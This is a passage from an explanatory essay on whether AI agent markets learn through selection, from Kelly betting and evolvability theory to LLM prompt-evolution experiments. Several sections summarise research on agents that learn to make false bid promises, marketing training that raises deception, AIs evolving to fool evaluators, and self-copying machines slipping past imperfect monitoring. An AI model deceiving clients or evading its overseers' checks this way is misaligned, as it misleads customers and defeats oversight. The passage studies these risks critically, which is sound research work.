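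Impatience matters because money that a trader spends cannot grow. On the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a Kelly bettor that puts the probability of heads at 0.9 gains on one that puts it at 0.7 by about 12% per toss in the long run. If the owner of the accurate agent withdraws 20% of its balance after each toss and the other owner withdraws nothing, the less accurate agent will end up with nearly all the money. The same would happen if running costs took 20% of the accurate agent's balance each round.

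When traders are equally patient, complete markets favour those who learn by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start. Among these learners, survival also depends on how many unknown quantities each has to estimate, because a trader can lose money while learning them. Unlike the three stubborn bettors, these traders learn individually.

Blume and Easley find that these conclusions can fail in incomplete markets, where traders' preferences can affect who survives and accurate beliefs may not be enough. For example, a trader who wrongly fears a disaster may save more than a well-informed trader and outlast them. If the two could bet on the disaster, the well-informed trader could win the other's money. Without such a bet, the fearful trader loses nothing by being wrong and benefits from the extra saving.

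Markets for AI agents are likely to be very incomplete. A customer pays for a translation or a piece of code, but rarely offers odds on whether the code will still work next year. An agent that correctly expects a software library to change may have no way to profit from that prediction, while one that expects no change keeps its customers and its money. Wealth may therefore reflect thrift, low prices or luck as much as accuracy.

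### What the starting set rules out

Even under ideal conditions, betting only moves money among the three agents and doesn't change their beliefs. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, the agent that believes 0.7 does best. After 20 tosses with 18 heads, it will own more than 99% of the money. The price then stays near 0.7, because a weighted average of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 cannot exceed 0.7. Shalizi proves a general version of this result, showing that under certain technical conditions, when every hypothesis is wrong, the weight moves to whichever is closest to the truth, measured by long-run log loss.

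The market can briefly predict better than any of its agents when the true probability lies between their beliefs. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the agents believing 0.5 and 0.7 hold equal wealth, and the other agent has none, the price is exactly 0.6. But runs of heads or tails shift wealth toward one agent, and after a thousand tosses one of the two usually holds over 90% of it. Shifting wealth this way selects for the single best agent and can destroy a mixture that predicts better. Shalizi notes that several wrong models with different mistakes can predict better together, so keeping more than one may help.

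A change in the coin causes a different problem. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time for 100 tosses and 30% of the time from then on. The agent believing 0.3 is now right, but its balance has shrunk to less than a trillionth of a unit, and it will typically take about 310 more tosses to become the richest. In a real market, an operator that closes nearly empty accounts would delete this agent before the coin changed, because its balance would be down to about 0.01 after the first 30 tosses.

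When agents bet more cautiously, the market price depends more on recent outcomes. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated agents that stake a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends, which is equivalent to moving each agent's belief four-fifths of the way towards the market price. Wealth stayed more evenly spread, and an outcome from 17 periods earlier counted about half as much towards the price as a new one. The price was also more volatile, which is a drawback if the coin never changes but probably worth accepting if it does.

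By the definition of learning used for agents and lineages, the population of bettors has learned which member to trust. Past tosses caused the shift in wealth, the balances store it, and the new price predicts future tosses of the same coin better than the old one did. Copying the richest agent into a new market with equal balances would transfer only its original belief, because the agent itself never learned from the tosses.

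A market is more limited when its agents produce whole pieces of work than when they bet. A market price can average two bettors' beliefs, but a customer who needs a contract translated gets one agent's translation. The most the market can do is send each job to the agent that does it best.

A better agent would quickly gain a larger share of the money in the coin market, but somebody would have to build it first. A fourth Kelly bettor that believed 0.9 and entered with a thousandth of the money would typically catch up with the agent believing 0.7 after about 60 tosses.

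## Where new behaviour comes from

Moving money between the three bettors in the coin market could not raise the price above 0.7, but copying with variation can, if the best bettor produces a copy that believes 0.75 and that copy produces one that believes 0.8. How far a lineage's beliefs can shift this way depends on whether the intermediate changes are profitable.

### Why small steps matter

Suppose a prompt has 20 optional instructions, each on or off, and one of the 2²⁰ combinations (about a million) is best. An experimenter makes 20 copies of a prompt, switches a different instruction in each, and keeps the most profitable copy for the next round. If every correct setting adds a little income, and luck doesn't affect income, this procedure finds the best prompt within 20 rounds and 400 copies.

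The same procedure is useless if an agent earns nothing until all 20 settings are right. An agent with 18 correct settings then goes bankrupt just as one with none does, so the experimenter can only keep trying combinations, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

Darwin recognised that the evolution of the eye would seem absurd unless eyes varied slightly and selection could act on each variation. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) expressed this requirement mathematically by asking which behaviours a lineage can reach with a realistic number of copies and generations.

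### What can evolve, and what cannot

Valiant describes each situation x by n yes-or-no facts. An ideal function f gives the best response to every situation, either +1 or −1, and the lineage's current rule r gives its actual response. The performance of the rule is

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x)

where D(x) is how often situation x occurs. A rule that is always right scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

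Each generation tests a limited number of variants of r on a limited sample of situations. If any variants beat r by at least a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none does, a variant that performs about as well as r may replace it, so the lineage can drift through changes that bring no immediate benefit.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process reaches a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε, for any function in the class and from any starting rule, where ε is the permitted error. The numbers of variants, samples and generations may grow no faster than a polynomial in n and 1/ε, such as n², which rules out exponential growth such as 2ⁿ.

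Suppose an agent has to decide which jobs to accept, and every combination of facts about a job is equally common. A job is worth taking only if the client pays in advance, the files are readable and the deadline is more than a day away. A rule of this kind, which requires every fact on a list to be true, is a monotone conjunction. Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all situations are equally common. One successful lineage might go like this:

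| Rule for accepting a job | Performance |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | −0.75 |
| The client is new | 0 |
| New client, pays in advance | 0.50 |
| New client, pays in advance, readable files | 0.75 |
| New client, pays in advance, readable files, long deadline | 0.875 |
| Pays in advance, readable files, long deadline | 1 |

Whether the client is new has nothing to do with whether the job is worthwhile. Adding a condition based on it still helps at first, because most jobs are bad and the agent now turns half of them down. Dropping the condition improves performance only once the three relevant conditions are in place.

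Now suppose that all situations are equally common and that a job is worth taking if an odd number of certain facts are true, which makes the correct answer a parity function. A rule that ignores even one of the relevant facts is right exactly half the time, because changing that fact reverses the correct answer but not the rule's answer. An almost complete rule therefore scores 0, the same as guessing. With 50 facts, any of which might be relevant, there are about 10¹⁵ parity functions, and the scores give almost no guidance on which is correct. Valiant showed that parity functions are not evolvable when all situations are equally common, however the lineage represents its rules and whatever changes it tries.

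People can learn parity functions quite easily from individual examples. Each job and its result give an equation about which facts matter, and a little over 50 accurate records are usually enough to identify all the facts that matter. An agent's bank balance is only the sum of the results, so the information in the individual records is lost.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning that uses only "correlational statistical queries". The learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how well it agrees with the target on average, without ever seeing an individual example. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) outlines both directions of the proof. Evolution needs no information beyond such estimates, so whatever can evolve can also be learned from them. For the converse, Feldman builds an evolutionary algorithm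 that simulates the learner's queries.

Feldman's construction is a strong reply to the claim that selection only filters. It shows that a lineage can learn in a precise sense, although it learns less than someone who examines individual results. But the construction uses a form of rule and a set of possible changes chosen to suit the task, and nothing guarantees that an ordinary agent market will have these.

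A polynomial number of samples can also be very large. In Valiant's proof for conjunctions, the number of samples grows as (n/ε)⁶. With n = 10 facts and a permitted error of ε = 0.1, that is on the order of a trillion situations for each variant. A less cautious analysis might require far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee learning in a market that runs for a few dozen rounds.

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, ran Valiant's process on a computer. It succeeded on parity only with five variables, but on monotone conjunctions it reached the pass mark of 0.95 in one or two generations, even with 50 variables. The conjunction result is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always answers "no" passes whenever the target has six or more conditions. A conjunction of 25 facts, for example, is true in about one situation in 33 million,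 so that rule scores almost 1. Likewise, an agent that rejected every job would look very accurate in a market where nearly all the jobs were bad.

Valiant suggests that more complex behaviour evolves through a series of targets, each useful by itself, and that the results of one stage become building blocks for the next. Agents might first earn money by extracting dates from contracts, and their descendants might then use those dates to warn clients about deadlines. If customers paid only for a complete legal review, neither step would earn any income.

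### Whether evolved structure carries over

Valiant's guarantee covers new situations of the kind the lineage has already met. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) go further. Learning theory explains how a series of small adjustments can store knowledge from past experience and use it to guide future behaviour, and they argue that evolution by natural selection can do this too.

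The proposed mechanism is that selection changes the kinds of variation a lineage produces. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes a model by Pavlicev and colleagues in which a gene controls how strongly two traits vary together. The traits evolve a positive correlation if selection repeatedly favours an increase in both, and a negative one if it favours one trait and disfavours the other. Later offspring then tend to vary in directions that were useful in the past.

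An agent lineage could acquire the same kind of structure. Suppose clients keep switching between short, plain reports and long, technical ones. Lineage A has separate instructions for length and vocabulary, each of which changes in 1% of copies. Lineage B has one instruction, "write for executives" or "write for engineers", which also changes in 1% of copies. When the clients switch, about one in 100 of B's copies suits them at once, compared with one in 10,000 of A's. Repeated switching therefore favours B, even though both lineages earn the same while demand doesn't change. If the agents later write presentations for clients who want the same combinations of length and vocabulary, B will have an advantage there too.

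B loses its advantage if the old pattern disappears, because its single instruction ties brevity to plain language and makes it harder to satisfy clients who want short, technical reports. Selection also may not find the general pattern at all. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) warn in *How evolution learns to generalise* that it may settle on "quick fixes" instead. In an agent market, a quick fix might be a separate template for each regular client, which would earn just as much until a new client arrived.

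So under Watson and Szathmáry's argument, generalisation is possible but not automatic. An experimenter could test for it with held-out tasks that keep the underlying pattern but change the details, then use tasks that break the pattern to find out what the lineage had lost by learning it.

### Evolution without a reward signal

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually clean evidence that selection can produce behaviour that a system's designers did not supply. The simulations used grid worlds of up to about a million cells, with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent had its own small neural network, with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory.

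The agents had no money, but every action used some water and energy, and an agent that used too much of either soon died. To reproduce, an agent also had to collect enough spare biomass, the material that made up its body. Its child received a copy of its network with a little random noise added to the parameters. The agents had no score to maximise, and Aaron Walsman, who led the study, told the Kempner Institute that they could change only through mutation.

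In a world with water beside a beach, agents without a compass sometimes wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on the land, so the agents in the water had less and less to eat. In one such run, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

Agents with a compass started out the same way, but some drifted into the corners of the map, where they were relatively safe. After about 150,000 steps, a few began walking inland to eat the accumulated biomass and then returning to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived for the full two million steps. Holding a steady direction had already helped agents stay in a corner, so the longer trips may have developed from that ability.

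Bejjani and colleagues repeated the experiment four times at each of five world sizes. In worlds of 256 × 256 cells or more, foraging trips emerged in every run with a compass. They emerged less reliably in smaller worlds, where populations died out more often. Walsman's explanation is that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population, which leaves more time for useful behaviour to become established.

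The shape of the land also mattered. All four populations with a compass learned to forage on an island and on an isthmus, but only three did beside a channel and two around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the island and isthmus were easier because walking straight east or west always leads back to water. This fits the requirement for small useful steps, since even a very simple rule is useful in those worlds.

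Other agents could see a seven-by-seven patch of cells. They moved less and ate more than agents without vision, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed another agent. This kill rate is weaker evidence of hunting than it seems, because blind agents also had high kill rates at times, apparently when they crowded together.

The founders' networks began with random parameters, and random noise supplied all the variation. Neither could have contained knowledge of how to forage inland, so selection must have built it up. The designers helped by providing the compass and actions such as eating, attacking and reproducing. Each run started from new random networks, so success on the island and the isthmus doesn't show that agents from one could survive on the other.

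### When a language model writes the changes

Random typing is not a practical way to improve a written prompt. If a program types 15 characters at random, choosing from 26 letters and a space, its chance of producing "check your work" is about one in 3 × 10²¹. A language model can write the phrase on its first attempt because it was trained on a lot of human advice. Valiant's definition allows changes written by a language model, since it requires only that a computer can generate the changes efficiently and that they do not depend on individual results.

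A language model can therefore make a large, sensible change in a single step, where random variation would need many small ones. But the market may then contribute very little to a better prompt. Picking one parent from 16 prompts conveys at most four bits of information, equivalent to four yes-or-no answers about what is profitable. Twenty such choices convey at most 80 bits. If English carries about one bit per character, as common estimates suggest, a 100-word prompt contains roughly 600 bits. Most of its content must then have come from the model or from whoever wrote the first prompt, although the 80 bits could still include the most important instructions.

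In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) describes experiments that placed 16 agents on a grid, where they had to consume food every turn or die. All of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could gather food, move, fight or trade. Their prompts contained no advice on strategy, but they still traded. Pasichnyk attributes this to the strategic knowledge in the model's training data, and calls the training "genetic memory".

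Agents made 11 and 12 trades in two games with a food cost of 2, 29 in a game with a cost of 5, and 8 in a game with a cost of 7. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure is best for cooperation. But the game at a cost of 7 ended after 20 turns, while the other three lasted 60. Its agents traded about twice as often per turn as those at a cost of 2, so the low total mostly reflects early deaths. The peak at 5 also rests on a single game.

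"Genetic memory" is a reasonable description because the agents had abilities they did not learn in the game. But an animal's genes come from ancestors that survived and reproduced, while the model learned about trade from human writing. Agents in one game inherited nothing from agents in another, so food shortages could only bring out behaviour that the model could already produce.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that centred on inheritance between generations. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent could give resources to another, which received twice the amount given. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but an individual does better by keeping its resources, unless others notice and give it less in return. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation, and the language model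 wrote strategies for six newcomers after seeing the survivors' strategies. The process ran for ten generations.

Populations based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on average than those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those based on GPT-4o. The Claude agents' strategies also became more elaborate, with rules for judging how a recipient had treated others. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful. The survival rule was the same each time and the results were very different, so the model evidently mattered a great deal.

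The design cannot show how much selection contributed. Suppose the model tends to write strategies that give away six percentage points more than the ones it has just read. Even if survivors were chosen at random, the population's average would rise by three points per generation, because half of its members are new. After nine rounds of replacement, agents that had given away 40% of their resources would be giving 67%. Selection might have strengthened such a trend, weakened it or had no effect. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a neutral control, which Pilgrim and colleagues included in their arithmetic market. The agents could also have adjusted their strategies before any were eliminated, because the prompt stated that the best-performing half would survive.

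### Telling elicitation from new ability

An improvement that passes a neutral control may still be elicitation. One way to check is to give the founder many attempts at each problem. If the founder has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, 20 independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. In that case, an evolved prompt that is right 85% of the time on the first attempt has made an existing ability more reliable.

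The test works only with answers that are hard to guess, such as those to long multiplication problems, because enough guesses at a yes-or-no question will always produce the right answer. If the founder fails a problem in all 1,000 attempts and its descendant solves it nearly every time, the case for a new ability is much stronger. Elicitation can still be worth a lot of money, because better reliability could decide whether an agent survived the fines in the arithmetic market.

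Another comparison can show whether the market did more than try many prompts. If it produced 500 prompts over its lifetime, the experimenter can have the same model write 500 independently and choose the best with the same amount of testing. If that prompt matches the market's evolved prompt on held-out tasks, the lineage gained nothing from building one change on another, even though selecting among the prompts was useful.

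These tests can show that a model already had an ability, but they can't prove that it lacked one, because nobody can try every possible prompt. The evidence is clearer when a task depends on a fact the model could not have known. For example, a supplier may write 04/03 on its invoices to mean 4 March, with nothing in the documents to show whether the day or the month comes first. If half the copies in a lineage read the day first and half read the month first, those that read the month first will lose money on late payments and leave fewer descendants. The surviving prompts then contain a fact about the supplier that came from the market. A single message from the supplier would have given an agent the same fact, provided the agent could store it.

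## What happens when the market pays for the wrong thing

A lineage could learn how one supplier writes its dates because late payments cost money. Other habits may matter just as much to customers without affecting an agent's balance. Selection can still change those habits, possibly for the worse, if they tend to occur with habits that do affect the balance. Pilgrim and colleagues demonstrated this by running their arithmetic market under two payment rules.

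### Two price lists, two populations

The accuracy market was the version with fines, and it did not charge agents for writing. The token market also paid 100 units per answer, but it had no penalty for errors and charged 1 unit for every token the agent wrote. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market and the neutral control ten times, using the same ten sets of questions for all three.

Every founding prompt was a rewrite of one plain instruction, which told the agent that it worked for an arithmetic service and should submit a number. The founders were right 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. With these averages, an agent would lose about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 210 in the token market, and would go bankrupt in its fifth round in either. The two markets were therefore about equally harsh at the start, but they ended very differently:

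| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
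| Largest lineage's share of the final agents | 47% | 93% | 32% |

By the final rounds, prompts in the accuracy market included "Work through each problem step by step" and "Double-check your calculations". Prompts in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Every agent still submitted an answer in every round, so a customer of the token market would still have received answers, but nine out of ten would have been wrong.

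At the end, the population in the token market still could not pay for itself. The average agent wrote 160 tokens, which loses 60 units a round and leads to bankruptcy after 17 rounds. The founders had gone bankrupt faster, but an agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit.

In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral control, which replaced agents at almost the same rate, so turnover alone does not explain it. Lineage loss in the accuracy market is harder to compare with the control because that market replaced fewer than half as many agents, which gave its founding lineages fewer chances to disappear.

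### How much the rewriting contributed

An equation from evolutionary theory shows exactly what the neutral control measures. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of any trait z into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xᵢ* (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Here f is fitness and f̄ is its average. The first term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more descendants. In the second term, xᵢ* is the share of type i after selection, zᵢ is that type's trait value, and zᵢ′ is the average trait value among its copies. This term measures how copies differ from their parents.

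Suppose a population averages 50% accuracy, the market picks parents that average 70%, and their rewritten copies average 75%. If the copies replace the whole population, accuracy rises by 25 points, 20 from selection and 5 from rewriting. If parents are picked at random, selection contributes nothing on average, so any consistent change comes from the rewriting.

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral control. The probability of a result at least this extreme by chance was 0.039, which would usually count as significant. But Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, and correcting for this raised the figure to 0.117. They report no significant change but accept that they cannot rule out some bias. With only ten runs, a rise this large is still reason to suspect bias, even though it was not significant. The bias may come from the rewriting model, which was allowed to add or remove constraints,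 because a two-sentence prompt leaves much more room for additions.

Biased copying probably explains less than half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. The neutral control gained 29 points, about half as much, but its prompts were rewritten more often. It replaced 10% of its agents each round, so the prompts in the last round had gone through an average of 2.4 rewrites since the founders. At the accuracy market's replacement rate, the average would be about 0.9. If each rewrite added about 12 points, as in the neutral control, biased copying would explain about 11 of the 57 points.

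This estimate is rough because the market did not choose parents at random and because another rewrite may add little to a prompt that already includes instructions to be careful. In the direct comparison, which does not depend on this estimate, final accuracy was 27 points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral control, and the difference remained significant after the correction.

The token market's result is more convincing because it runs against the bias in copying. In the control, rewriting tended, if anything, to make answers longer and more accurate, yet the token market ended with shorter answers and accuracy 57 points lower than the control's. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the increase in answer length in the accuracy market, where answers were not significantly longer than in the control.

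The accuracy market passes a modest version of the tests for learning. The improvement carried over to new sums of the same form. It persisted in the prompts, so it belongs to the lineages, and the control gives fair evidence that selection caused a good part of it. Much of the improvement was probably elicitation, but the experiment didn't compare the evolved prompts with any written by a person.

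The token lineages also learned, if performance is measured only by money. Their average loss fell from about 210 units a round to 60 on sums they had never seen. But a customer who needed the right answer would have preferred the founders.

### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and token use across all 1,751 agents that completed a task. The correlation was about as strong in the neutral control as in the markets, so selection did not create it. Language models do long multiplication better when they write out the steps. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so the steps had to appear in the answer, where each token cost money.

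Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, distinguish selection, which acts on the traits that individuals display within a generation, from the evolutionary response, which also depends on inheritance. In the notation of Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014), the response is

Δz̄ = Gβ

where Δz̄ lists the changes in the average traits. The selection gradients in β give the effect of each trait on relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. The matrix G contains the inherited variation in each trait and the covariances between traits. For tokens (t) and accuracy (a), the equation becomes

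Δt̄ = Gₜₜβₜ + Gₜₐβₐ

Δā = Gₜₐβₜ + Gₐₐβₐ

In the token market βₐ is zero, because errors carry no penalty, but accuracy still changes by Gₜₐβₜ. Suppose inherited token use has a standard deviation of 100 tokens, inherited accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then Gₜₜ is 10,000, Gₐₐ is 400 and Gₜₐ is 1,600. If each extra token lowers relative fitness by 0.5%, one generation of selection reduces average token use by 50 tokens and average accuracy by 8 percentage points.

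The correlation does not make this outcome inevitable. If each point of accuracy also raised fitness by 2%, the two effects on accuracy would cancel out, and token use would still fall by 18. Costs would fall more slowly, because the market would favour only agents that used fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

The equation predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. Accuracy fell by about 0.18 points for each token saved in the token market, but rose by about 0.44 points for each token added in the accuracy market. The equation assumes that copies resemble their parents on average, but a language model can rewrite a whole prompt at once and may do so with a bias. A population that starts at 37% accuracy also has less room to fall than to rise.

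Sober's sorting toy, which lets only the smallest balls fall through its holes to the bottom, illustrates a related distinction. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. The token market selected for brevity, which led to selection of inaccurate agents. A brief agent that answered correctly would have done as well as a brief one that guessed, so giving the agents a calculator might have prevented the collapse without changing the prices.

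Different prices could also have prevented it. At the end of the accuracy market, the average agent wrote 443 tokens per answer and was right 94% of the time. At the end of the token market, the average agent wrote 160 and was right 10% of the time. At 1 unit per token, the longer answers cost 283 units more each. That extra cost is worthwhile only if a correct answer earns at least about 337 units (283/0.84) more than a wrong one.

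If a customer paid 500 units for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, the careful agent would make an average profit of 27 units a round and the hasty agent would lose 110. But somebody would then have to check the answers, which is easy with arithmetic and much harder with legal advice or a promise to finish a project on time.

### Winning bids with false promises

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which clients choose between promises they cannot check. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a contract. One client, for example, needed an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. The first bidder would do it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, while the second could finish in 10 days but needed at least $6,500. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders wrote, and the winner never had to do the work. Another instance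 of GPT-4o compared the bidders' claims with the truth, but its findings did not affect who won.

After a session, an agent reviewed the conversation and the result, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote the instructions in its own prompt. It did this once. No agent went bankrupt or left copies, so the change came from reflection. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these agents knew they were competing and received feedback.

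Ying and colleagues tested six leading models from 2025. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and made false claims in more of their turns.

Before any reflection, between 84% and 94% of the agents' sessions already contained at least one falsehood, so it is misleading to say that deception emerged. The starting win rates are also puzzling, because the client's prompt asked it to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet in one-shot bidding neither side won more than 12% of the contracts with any model. This makes it hard to say how much better the agents became at bidding.

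Ying and colleagues then took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Qwen and Gemini agents encouraged to deceive won every time, whereas a Qwen agent encouraged to be honest won 67% of the time. The researchers conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. But all these agents were allowed to deceive, and even those encouraged to be honest made false claims in about 40% of their turns. The test therefore compares more deceptive agents with less deceptive ones, and doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would have done.

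They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common in a population. A single rewrite by one agent against an opponent that does not adapt cannot show this.

Harris analyses selection for deception, though only mathematically. In Harris's model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. If fooling the evaluators earns computing power on top of what real ability earns, the population evolves towards both ability and deception. The result assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself.

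Harris suggests that objective criteria for reproduction, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, could reduce the risk. This would help against bidders that lie about their deadlines. It would not have been enough in the token market, where the token count was objective but didn't measure what the customer wanted.

### Training on an audience's preferences

Market feedback can also change the model itself. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

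The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new items in each task. After training with the second method, Llama wrote sales pitches that beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time. Human judges preferred the trained model's pitch at a similar rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The trained models often became less honest, but the rates of dishonesty were mostly low. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in 2.28% of Llama's sales pitches before this training and 2.60% afterwards. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a relative increase of 189%. The same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.78% to 5.53%.

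The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns increased again. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. So the harm from competition depends on what the audience likes.

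The readers selected between messages, but no agent was removed, and the lasting change came from training, which altered the model's parameters. The success on new items makes this a stronger case of learning by a single system than either of the prompt experiments. However, El and Zou compare the trained models mainly with untrained ones. A neutral control, like the one in the arithmetic market, would be another copy trained on a randomly chosen message from each pair. It would show how much of the dishonesty comes from the audience's preferences and how much from training a model on its own writing.

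### Machines that make more machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) consider an economy where the unpriced trait is a machine's tendency to copy itself. Each machine uses electricity to produce output, and its software divides that output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets but cannot change its software.

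Suppose each machine can produce three units of output. The efficient type makes one copy, to replace itself, and two units of goods. A small copying error creates a second type that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If firms treat the two alike, the number of machines of the second type grows by 10% each generation. Starting at one in a thousand machines, the second type would equal the efficient type in number after about 73 generations.

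Prices can stop this if buyers know exactly what software each machine runs. The market can then set the price of greedy machines at zero, so a firm earns nothing from the extra copies and has no reason to supply the electricity to make them. If buyers know nothing about the software, the greedy machines spread. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only machines, each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, and people have nothing to consume.

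Ely and Szentes prove that the same disaster follows even if buyers can observe a machine's behaviour almost perfectly. For example, suppose buyers measure the number of copies a machine made, with a measurement error of at most 0.1. An efficient machine can produce any reading up to 1.1, so buyers must accept all of these. Suppose also that the probability of an error falls in a straight line as the error gets larger, reaching zero at 0.1.

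A machine that makes 1.01 copies exceeds the limit only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves an average of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies, so it spreads. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exceeds the limit 12.5% of the time, so it leaves an average of only about 0.92 copies and dies out. This monitoring stops large departures from efficiency but not small ones.

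This is a mathematical model of pure selection, in which no machine learns and the only variation comes from copying errors. The proof also assumes that the largest errors in monitoring measurements are vanishingly rare, which may not hold in practice. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1.01 copies would exceed the limit 5% of the time. If buyers destroyed its copies each time, it would average 0.96 copies and die out too.

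## How bankruptcy compares with reward as a teaching signal

An agent market can be compared to reinforcement learning with real money, where bankruptcy is a harsh form of reward. The mathematics supports this comparison better than one might expect, but for whole populations rather than individual agents. Reinforcement learning turns rewards into lasting improvements, so if the comparison is sound, a market should be able to do the same.

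### Selection by consequences

In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that one kind of cause works at three levels. At each level, something varies, and variants with good results become more common. Natural selection favours inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. Through operant conditioning, Skinner's name for learning from the results of one's own actions, a rat presses a lever more often if pressing it has brought food. Cultures keep practices that help the group.

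The parallel leaves out the difference between fatal and nonfatal mistakes, which matters for agents. An animal can do better on a later attempt only if it survives its mistake, as a rat does when it presses the wrong lever fifty times in an afternoon before pressing the right one.

### One learner that changes like a population

The economist John Cross proposed a simple rule in 1973 for an individual that learns only from its own payoffs. The learner chooses each action with some probability. If it chooses action a and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, the probability of a becomes

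pₐ′ = pₐ + δu(1 − pₐ)

and the probability of every other action shrinks by a factor of 1 − δu, so that the total is still 1. The number δ is the step size.

Suppose a learner is equally likely to answer hastily, for a payoff of 0.4, or carefully, for a payoff of 0.8, and δ is 0.1. A careful answer raises the probability of answering carefully from 0.50 to 0.54. A hasty answer lowers it to 0.48, because a hasty answer also has a positive payoff. On average, the probability rises to 0.51.

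The average change for any action is δpₐ(uₐ − ū), where ū is the learner's average payoff. This has the same form as the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) proved that, in the limit of ever smaller steps and more frequent trials, luck averages out and the learner's probabilities follow the equation exactly.

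The limit holds only with tiny steps, a great many trials and a fixed stretch of time. With large steps, early luck can decide which method the learner adopts. If δ is 1, the learner above has about a 22% chance of never trying the careful method, because every hasty answer makes the next one more likely. Ianni points out in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement* that players who follow Cross's rule may fail to settle on an equilibrium even if they start close to it and would lose by departing from it.

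In small agent markets, population shares also change in large steps. Replacing one agent out of 20 can change a lineage's share by five percentage points at once, so Börgers and Sarin's result is at best a rough guide to these markets.

Conversely, according to *Basins of Attraction*, imitation by individuals amounts to reinforcement learning by the population. But the shared equation does not guarantee good behaviour. According to *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992), players who always choose the best reply to what the population did in the previous period do not necessarily drive out players who inherit a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is one that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

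### What one trial contributes

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on policy gradients. In its basic form, this method estimates how to change the model's parameters from one answer:

g = (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

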